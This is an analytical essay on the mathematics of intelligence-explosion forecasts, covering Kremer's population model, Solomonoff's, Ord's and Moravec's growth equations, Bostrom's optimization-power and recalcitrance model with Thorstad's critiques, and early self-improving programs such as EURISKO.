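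Two quantities that both rise over time can correlate without one causing the other, so Kremer also compared regions that had no contact. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions began with similar technology, but the larger ones had more people and so, on Kremer's account, should have advanced faster. In 1500, their levels of technology did rank in order of size. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas, which had cities and calendars, had 0.36, and Australia had 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs and spear-throwers. On tiny Flinders Island, the population had died out thousands of years earlier.

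If population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. This suggests that population mattered, but the regions also differed in climate, soil and the plants and animals they started with. The exact equation fits the data less well than the ranking does. With its constant chosen to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. The comparison is good evidence that larger populations innovate more, but only weak evidence that the exponent is exactly 2.

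Kremer's model also explains why the loop ended. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improved faster than the population could grow, output per person began to rise and kept rising. Extra income had meant more surviving children when incomes were low, but at high incomes parents had fewer children as schooling spread and working time became more valuable. New ideas then stopped speeding up population growth, although more people still meant more ideas. According to the research institute IISD, the average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the United Nations' 2024 figures. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

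*End of the world in 2026?* argues instead that the 1960 model failed because it left out the limits of the earth's resources. Those limits would have stopped the growth eventually, but it slowed while people were getting richer and better fed. Kremer's account explains this, whereas a shortage of resources would not.

This history is relevant to the singularity hypothesis because it shows that self-reinforcing growth does not always die out early. In Kremer's figures, the human population rose 24,000-fold in a million years before its growth rate peaked. But the acceleration needed both links, and it ended when one of them failed, for a reason that had little to do with the famines many people were predicting. A loop of AI research also needs two links, because better AI must keep producing more research and that research must keep producing better AI. Evidence that one link is strong does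 not show that the other will hold.

### Computers that improve computers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) replaces the people in the feedback loop with machines. Solomonoff estimated that the cost of computing was halving about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. If machines could do that research, cheaper computing would buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

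In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord restates the model in its simplest form. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the new computers, so they work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

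Almost all the growth comes at the end. The first doubling takes two of the four years. The tenth, which completes a thousandfold gain, finishes about a day and a half before the end, and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes the researchers would have to design a faster computer, have it manufactured and move onto it, so the pattern must break down before then.

Solomonoff's own version also includes money. It has two equations:

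dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines combined, with the human community set at 1. The amount of computing a dollar buys is x, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and each dollar adds more as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the research community. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

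For any positive spending, c reaches infinity on some date. If R is 1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, c reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over twenty-one, so cutting spending by 99 percent delays the date by only about seventeen years.

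Solomonoff considered the middle case realistic. He expected that by about 2025, ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars, and he assumed spending of ten million dollars a year. He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years.

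His equations give less support to that forecast than they seem to. They put the community at ten times its original size about fourteen months before infinity, and at a hundred times only about six weeks before. The hundredfold forecast therefore relies on the equations in almost exactly the period when Solomonoff warned they would fail. A tenfold gain is a safer inference, though it too depends on the second equation.

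That equation assumes that every halving of cost takes the same total amount of research. In Ord's version, if each doubling of speed needs 50 percent more research than the one before, the second doubling takes a year and a half instead of one year, and speed reaches infinity after eight years instead of four. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, the researchers' greater speed only offsets the extra work. Every doubling then takes two years, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord notes that improving computers has in fact required more and more labour and capital.

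### How little acceleration is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions that would still lead to infinity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a model in which computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and knowledge increases that power in turn. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power, but then conceded that this was too optimistic, since a new idea often makes an old one obsolete. If power is only proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. To his surprise, both reach infinity on a finite date if power is proportional to the square of knowledge. Power would grow this way if each computer's power and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003)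 shows that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the date gets later as the exponent approaches 1.

The condition is easier to picture with generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design the next, and the nth generation works n times as fast as the first. The design times are two years multiplied by 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Their sum grows slowly but without limit, so speed never becomes infinite by a fixed date. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, the multipliers are 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 1.65, so speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. This happens even though the percentage gain in speed shrinks each round. The tenth generation is only 100 times as fast as the first, compared with 512 times in the version where speed doubles every round. The borderline is only slightly above the n-fold case, at roughly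 n times its logarithm.

Moravec's result weakens one assumption but still assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. In a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), Hal Finney objected to this because he expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Diminishing returns could change the outcome in borderline cases. If knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, even the case that surprised Moravec would produce ordinary exponential growth.

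### What the standard equation leaves out

The population curve and Solomonoff's doublings follow almost the same rule. Economists often write it as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the quantity that grows, k is a constant, and r describes the returns. If r is 0, growth is linear. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a fixed date. For world population r was about 2.01, and for the four-year version of Solomonoff's model it is 2. Later models of AI software research use an equation of the same form.

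Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take one year.

| Returns (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7 percent longer | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
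| 1.1 | 7 percent shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29 percent shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years | 2 years |

In this table, growth is either at most exponential or reaches infinity on a fixed date. Ord shows that this follows from the equation and isn't true of growth in general. The time A takes to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that level. A reaches infinity on a fixed date if these times, added up from its starting level to infinity, have a finite sum. Otherwise it never does, however fast it grows.

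Ord's main example of growth that is super-exponential but not singular is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, as with Moravec's n-fold machines, and the sum of these times is infinite, so A is finite on every date. A squares itself in each interval of a fixed length, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

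The formula A log A could describe a population of A artificial researchers if each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. Moravec had found the same behaviour in 2003, and Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. In a continuous equation, only a narrow range of rules falls between exponential and singular growth. Multiplying A by log A twice instead of once is enough to bring the infinity back. If researchers duplicated each other's work, or ideas became harder to find, growth would fall to exponential or slower. The distinction would matter little if the continuous equations were a complete description.

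### Growth that comes in rounds

In continuous equations, every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, an AI system has to finish a better design, and someone has to train or build it, before the new system can do any research. Ord therefore divides growth into rounds. In round n, capability rises by some amount over a generation time Tₙ.

If every round takes a month, only twelve rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains are. The doubling time can still fall towards zero. If capability starts at 10 and squares every month, it doubles about three times in the first month, nearly seven times in the second and thirteen times in the third, but it never becomes infinite. A shrinking doubling time is evidence of super-exponential growth, but singular growth also requires the rounds to get shorter.

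Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
2. The gains from all the rounds have an infinite sum, so that capability passes every finite level.

If the times of the rounds have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

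Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation times fall as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each round multiplies capability A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth round, which ends after about two units of time, takes it to a number with 620 digits. This growth is not singular, because the generation times add up to infinity. In another example, the times fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, while round n adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, but it reaches infinity after about 100 units of time, and after 99 units capability has risen by only about 415.

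In these examples, the process that never reaches infinity would be far more dangerous than the one that does. The word "singular" describes what happens in the limit, so it can't be used to judge how much capability grows in any period that matters to people.

Falling birth rates made the population curve fail sooner, but generation time would have made it fail before its date anyway. A pregnancy takes about nine months, and a child needs many years to become a parent or an inventor. By the middle of 2025, the formula required the population to double in nine months, which would have been impossible even if every woman of childbearing age had borne a child.

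### The likely course of a finite explosion

AI research could reach a similar minimum. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In his sequence of phases, super-exponential growth therefore gives way to faster, machine-speed exponential growth before capability levels off.

Suppose a round of improvement takes people a year and raises capability by 10 percent. AI then makes each round 10 percent shorter than the last, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. This acceleration lasts a little over eight years and raises capability tenfold. After that, capability more than triples every year. Without the minimum, capability would have become infinite nine years after the shortening began, less than a year after rounds reached one month. Even with the minimum, capability grows a thousandfold in about twelve years, compared with 73 years at the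 original human pace.

The example leaves out the final limit, and where that limit lies affects the outcome more than whether the curve is singular. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chips might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks might fall far short of what other methods could do with the same computing power. Some knowledge might be missing from the training data. The original system might also have flaws that stop its successors much earlier. An explosion could end at any of these points, so it is a mistake to assume that the resulting system would be close to all-knowing.

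If the limit were high, the finite rise would be important even if the accelerating phase were short, because most hyperbolic growth happens in a small part of the total time. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, computers are only eight times as fast after three and a half years, but a thousand times as fast less than six months later. An equation that fits for just a few years could therefore describe most of the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If limits or harder research stopped the process at an eightfold speedup, the improvement would be large but much more ordinary.

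### What a finite record can show

Suppose, as Ord does, that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. Under dA/dt = kA^r, rising percentage growth is always hyperbolic, so an observer who trusted that equation would expect a date on which the measure becomes infinite. But if the pattern continues, this is the super-exponential growth described earlier, which never becomes infinite. The curve is approximately e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and passes a thousandfold gain in the fourteenth month. (On a different scale of measurement, the same progress might not even look super-exponential.)

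No finite set of measurements, however large, can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on all the later rounds. Two processes can match in every round so far and diverge in the next. According to Ord, high returns over some period are evidence for an explosion and low returns are evidence against it, but a later change in the returns can reverse either conclusion.

The exponent in the world population model was about 2, with a margin of error of roughly 0.01, and was based on estimates covering almost two thousand years. Even so, the percentage growth rate peaked within three years of the paper's publication. No one is likely to measure the returns to AI research so precisely, or over so long a period.

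Measurement errors matter most when r is close to 1. In the earlier table, growth never reaches infinity with returns of 0.9 but does so in fifteen years with returns of 1.1, and a noisy estimate could easily confuse the two. The same error matters much less for a thousandfold gain, which takes fourteen years at 0.9 and seven and a half at 1.1. Estimates of r are therefore more useful for forecasting a large finite rise than for deciding whether growth is singular, provided returns stay constant for long enough.

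Ord also recommends watching how the returns are changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the long initial training of a new model and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. Generation times are easier to interpret than a general score for intelligence because they are measured in days or months. They also set a firm limit on the most extreme forecasts. If each round requires a new model and training one still takes three months, there can be only four rounds in the next year, so a thousandfold gain in that year would require each round to multiply capability more than fivefold.

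## Nick Bostrom's growth model of 2014 and the record of computer chips

The growth equations of Solomonoff and Ord represent the returns to research with a single exponent, without explaining what makes returns high or low. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained the returns by separating how much design effort goes into an AI system from how hard the system is to improve. In his worked example, intelligence goes to infinity in eighteen months. The example assumes that each gain makes the next one easier, which Bostrom supports with the history of computer chips.

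### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation is

dI/dt = O / R

In this model, I is the system's intelligence. O is optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Intelligence rises twice as fast if optimization power doubles or recalcitrance halves.

Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it, and Bostrom expects them to supply more as a promising system attracts money and researchers. Later the system may pass what he calls the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Any further gain in its intelligence then increases the optimization power available for the next gain.

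Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places are left. He calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He considers a slow takeoff the least likely.

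The equation alone does not favour any of these. One can always calculate recalcitrance by dividing effort by the rate of improvement, so no observation could contradict the equation. A forecast also needs a claim about how effort and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises.

### The eighteen-month example

Bostrom starts before the crossover, when people apply a constant amount of effort and the system's intelligence doubles every eighteen months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, a system that is twice as intelligent must gain twice as many units a month from the same work. Recalcitrance must therefore be proportional to 1/I. Bostrom then supposes that this pattern continues after the crossover, and that the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence. If I is 1 at the crossover, the equation becomes

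dI/dt = c(1 + I) × I

The constant c is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month, which gives a doubling every eighteen months from human effort alone. The term (1 + I) is the total effort, 1 from people and I from the system. The last I is there because dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I is the same as multiplying by I. With t in months after the crossover, the solution is

I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

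The denominator reaches zero at 18 months, which makes intelligence infinite. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. Intelligence reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months, a hundred times after 17.7, and a thousand times about nineteen hours before the 18-month mark. The book gives the same results, with the thousandfold gain at 17.9 months.

The rows of the table differ only in how recalcitrance behaves. In every row, recalcitrance starts at 1 and people contribute the same constant effort. The last column shows how long those people would need if the AI did none of the work.

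| Recalcitrance as I rises | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinity | Thousandfold gain without the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months | 18 months | 15 years |
| Falls as 1/√I | 8.8 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 133 years |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Never | 2,160 years |
| Rises as √I | 12.7 months | 129 years | Never | 45,600 years |
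| Rises as I | 15.4 months | 2,150 years | Never | 1.1 million years |

The assumption about recalcitrance determines the result. The time to a thousandfold gain differs by a factor of more than 1,400 between the top and bottom rows, but the time to the first doubling differs by a factor of only about two. Someone who timed the first doubling but knew the starting effort only roughly could not tell which row applied.

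Bostrom called his scenarios "intended for illustration only" and expected physical limits to take effect before intelligence reached infinity. The computer scientist Ernest Davis still objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), defends the equations as a toy model. On this reading, Bostrom claims only that feedback after the crossover makes a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be.

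The table supports that modest claim, since the AI's help shortens the wait in every row. But a wait cut from 1.1 million years to 2,150 is still too long to be an intelligence explosion. To conclude that a slow takeoff is unlikely, Bostrom needs evidence that recalcitrance will fall, or at least not rise much.

### What it took to keep Moore's law going

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom uses a version in which computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. He describes the doubling time in his example as roughly in line with this record when combined with improvements in software. To infer falling recalcitrance from the record, he has to assume that people achieved those doublings with constant effort and that intelligence doubled along with the hardware.

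In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether effort has been constant in various industries. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, so dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers gives research productivity. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which puts researchers of different quality on one scale.

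Chips are a simple case because their density grew at a roughly constant rate for decades, so the productivity of researchers fell by the same factor as their number rose. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, each doubling took on average about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

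Other fields show the same trend. Thorstad cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not the researcher. He makes an exception for the part of the decline that occurs because people struggle to master a growing body of knowledge, a task AI systems are good at.

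Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that effort on chips was not constant, since chip-making absorbed ever more money and people. He concedes that Moore's law alone would not give such a rapid doubling after adjusting for this growth. He suggests that hardware and software progress together might. He may be right, but he gives no measurement of software progress to support the suggestion.

Thorstad also concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, but this is a mistake on Bostrom's definition, which measures effort per unit gained. The eighteenfold increase is in the effort per doubling, and later doublings added far more transistors. The 21.5 doublings that fit between 1971 and 2014 multiply density about three million times, so the effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip fell more than 100,000-fold.

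In Bostrom's terms, this means the recalcitrance of hardware fell roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, the correction would move the point at which intelligence becomes infinite in his example from month 18 to month 23. The finding that ideas get harder to find therefore does little on its own to weaken the example. A stronger objection would have to challenge the other assumption, that intelligence doubles when hardware does.

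Thorstad draws a strong argument from the record of computer chips. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who accepts this figure has to say what "intelligent" means here and why the next thousandfold gain should bring godlike powers when the earlier ones did not. Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, similarly argues on its blog that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold, which has been a big deal without fundamentally changing human existence.

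The history of chips is also limited as evidence about a takeoff because people did the designing throughout. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He guessed that the doubling time might go from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen. If he was right, better chips barely sped up the design of the next ones. This feedback could become much stronger if the designers themselves ran on the chips, as they do in Bostrom's model after the crossover. The historical record is therefore informative about recalcitrance but provides little evidence about how optimization power would grow once AI supplied it.

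### Brain emulations, libraries and spare computers

Bostrom did not rely on Moore's law alone. He also described several ways in which recalcitrance might drop when AI reaches the human level.

One is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The first emulation would require huge advances in scanning and image analysis, but improving it afterwards would mostly require software work. Programmers could add neurons to one region to see what happened, or find simpler models of neurons that ran faster. They could also scan people with different talents and copy the best workers. Bostrom expects the easiest of these improvements to run out. Thorstad accepts the early gains but objects that nothing in the scenario shows they would be large enough, or last long enough, to reach superintelligence. His objection seems right, because the scenario gives a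 reason to expect a burst of progress of unknown size.

A system could also improve by learning more. Bostrom imagines one that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. It would master the Library of Congress within weeks, and would then know far more than any person as well as think faster. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it "has only taken us so far". But no single person has read it all, and one mind that had might see connections that thousands of specialists miss.

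A bigger problem with the scenario is its timing. Bostrom says it applies if an AI reaches the human level before it can absorb this material. Developers of large language models instead trained systems on much of the internet while those systems were still well below the human level in most respects. A contributor to a LessWrong reading group on the book, in *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, judged that spare content and hardware had probably been used up already, and noted that each could provide only a one-off boost anyway.

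Bostrom calls the unused hardware a hardware overhang. When someone writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. How much this would help depends on how much hardware the first version needs. Bostrom estimates that a program that runs on one personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, but one that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. He gives the supercomputer case as one reason he cannot exclude a slow takeoff. Today's leading AI systems resemble that case, since they come from large projects with enormous computing budgets.

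Thorstad answers that computers have already had decades of rapid hardware growth without an astronomical gain in intelligence. That is a fair reply to the idea that faster chips make a program more intelligent, but a weaker one to the overhang argument, which requires only more copies of a system that can already do research. A million extra copies of a system as capable as a competent engineer might design a great deal, even though the same number of copies of a 1990s chess program would have designed nothing.

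Two other suggestions concern sudden changes. One is the single missing insight. In the other, a system has two parts, one with special methods for particular problems and one that reasons generally. As long as the special methods give better answers, improvements to general reasoning don't affect overall performance, and recalcitrance looks high. Once general reasoning gives better answers, overall performance suddenly starts to rise, even though general reasoning is improving no faster than before. Thorstad objects that both suggestions are bare possibilities. But the second shows a weakness in measuring recalcitrance by overall performance, which can stay flat while an important part of the system improves.

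### Physical limits

Even if research effort were unlimited, the laws of physics would eventually stop any given way of improving chips. Thorstad describes this happening to Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through it, and current technology can remove only a limited amount of heat. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they are hard to manufacture and quantum effects interfere with them. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others think it already has.

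These are limits on shrinking silicon transistors, and the limits on computing in general are much further off. In an estimate that MIRI quotes, Bostrom says a speedup of a millionfold or more over the human brain is physically possible. Light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors already switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. A researcher who thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Physics therefore doesn't rule out the thousandfold gain in Bostrom's example, although nobody knows how to build most of the hardware between today's chips and those limits.

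Construction time is a more immediate constraint. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough requires a giant particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than how fast the AI thinks. Better chips require mines, factories, specialised machines and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In the eighteen-month example, intelligence rises from a hundred to a thousand times its starting level in the last week, which is too short a time to design a new kind of chip and build a factory for it. Bostrom accepts that growth would be slower if it depended on physical construction. Growth in the steepest part of his curve would therefore have to come from software, or from hardware and content that already existed.

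### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The argument that intelligence lags behind hardware needs a measure of intelligence. Thorstad takes his main evidence from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares computing power with performance in five areas.

In their data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, computing power grew by 38 percent a year and the programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. In weather forecasting, ten times as much computing power reduced the error in temperature forecasts three days ahead by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In predicting how proteins fold, it added 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. At the oil company BP, it raised the success rate of exploratory offshore wells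 by 43 percentage points, after allowing for new oil getting harder to find.

In each case, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in hardware produces "at best" linear growth in intelligence. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

The data are better for some areas than others. The protein result depends on five data points. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable. Software also improved over the same decades, so part of the gain they associate with computing power may belong to better programs. They cite a study showing that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep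 Blue did so with far more computing power. Still, the chess result is probably about right, because the Deep Blue team independently estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to their 242.

The dispute is about what the result means, since Elo ratings, as Ord points out, are logarithms. The conversion is simple. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* gives the formula for the score that a player should expect against an opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

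expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. The table applies the formula to a chess program that starts with the same rating as a fixed opponent and gains 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Rating lead | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
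|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80 percent |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94 percent |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5 percent |

If computing power grows tenfold at regular intervals, the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially and the expected score levels off below 100 percent, although all three columns describe the same games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that the playing strength that determines the odds has no upper limit, although the chance of winning does. Chess programs may therefore keep improving for a very long time, but they are already strong enough to beat any human.

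Most of the other measures have limits too. A protein score cannot exceed 100, the share of a company's wells that succeed cannot exceed 100 percent, and a forecasting error cannot fall below zero. Such measures cannot grow exponentially for long, however good the system is, so a lack of exponential growth is weak evidence about intelligence. Other scales can make the same progress look explosive. In an example from Ord, the average time between failures goes to infinity as reliability rises towards 100 percent. A system that succeeds on 99.9 percent of tasks has only about 1 percent more successes than one that succeeds on 99 percent, but it goes ten times as long between mistakes. An infinite time between failures would mean only that the system never failed at tasks of that kind.

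Thorstad anticipates the complaint about his measures and invites defenders to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, saying that nobody has yet provided a plausible one. The odds of winning at chess are such a measure, so his claim that performance grows at best linearly does not hold up. His broader claim that performance grows less than proportionally with hardware is still correct, because ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by only four. Computing power grew about 100-million-fold over the period of the chess data, and at that rate the odds would have improved about 70,000-fold.

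### Which scale belongs in the equation

Bostrom's model assumes that the system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, so a system with twice the I must do twice as much design work. This is an empirical claim, and it cannot be true on every scale for measuring intelligence.

It cannot even be stated in Elo ratings. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains that only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every expected score the same, but a player rated 3,000 would no longer have twice the rating of one rated 1,500. The odds scale does have meaningful ratios, but nobody has shown that quadrupling a system's odds of winning a game makes it four times as productive at research. Intelligence tests would be no better, since Bostrom himself writes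 that if an AI had an IQ of 6,455, "we would have no idea" what it could do.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output. Bostrom borrows an argument from Yudkowsky that people see a wide gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they compare humans only with one another. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are close together. AI could then spend a long time below the human range and cross it quickly. If so, it is plausible that an AI's usefulness for research could jump while its measured intelligence rose smoothly. The argument does not show that the rise would continue at the same pace beyond Einstein, and it depends on the scale that is in dispute.

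The chip record shows how much the timing depends on how fast the AI's research effort grows with hardware. Suppose that people alone would at first double hardware every eighteen months, that each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last, and that AI does as much of the research as people at the start. If the AI's research effort then grows in proportion to hardware, hardware becomes infinite after 23 months. If the effort grows only fourfold for every tenfold gain in hardware, as the odds of winning do in chess, it takes about four years.

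If instead each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of effort, equal to what the AI contributed at the start, growth never becomes infinite. The doubling time falls to about five months by the sixth doubling, then rises again. By the twenty-sixth, it exceeds the original eighteen months, because the extra research each doubling requires has outgrown the extra effort. Hardware still grows a thousandfold in about five years, compared with at least fifteen at the original pace.

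These three worlds differ in more than the scale used to measure them. In the dispute about scales, Thorstad is right that a rising transistor count does not establish rising intelligence. Ord is also right that progress may be fast even when a chart of Elo ratings shows a straight line. Bostrom's model depends on how much useful research a better system adds, compared with how much the next improvement requires. Researchers can try to measure both without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

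## Programs that improved themselves, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Bostrom's model assumes that a better system will do more to improve itself. Researchers have tried to build programs like this since the 1970s, and the best recent ones do improve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026) describe a program that rewrote its own code for eight days and then matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. In a November experiment (*RSI-Env*, 2026), a system improved the software around its language model and then trained a better version of the model. Wen's survey of the field (*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 2026) concludes that such systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at finding more, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement can reliably accelerate. Explaining why the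 programs slowed or stopped requires knowing what each could change and who judged the changes.

### EURISKO and the space fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976. His earlier program AM had used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover mathematical concepts, but it could not discover new heuristics. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the new program stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. In one run, a heuristic led EURISKO to generalize a successful rule by replacing an "and" in the rule's conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant more often but was not useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and created a rule against making that kind of change.

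EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in the Traveller series in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most players would bring. EURISKO varied the design, simulated battles between the variants and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. One was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

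The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five of the enemy's twenty, but after five exchanges the enemy had none left. EURISKO won the national tournament with this fleet in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. EURISKO's "nearly extreme" rule still held after the change and helped it design a key ship for the second fleet. Something the program learned in one round of work therefore made the next easier, as recursive self-improvement requires.

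EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours in total, and roughly every twelve hours Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the first win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and said neither could have won without the other. EURISKO's discoveries were narrow. For instance, under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

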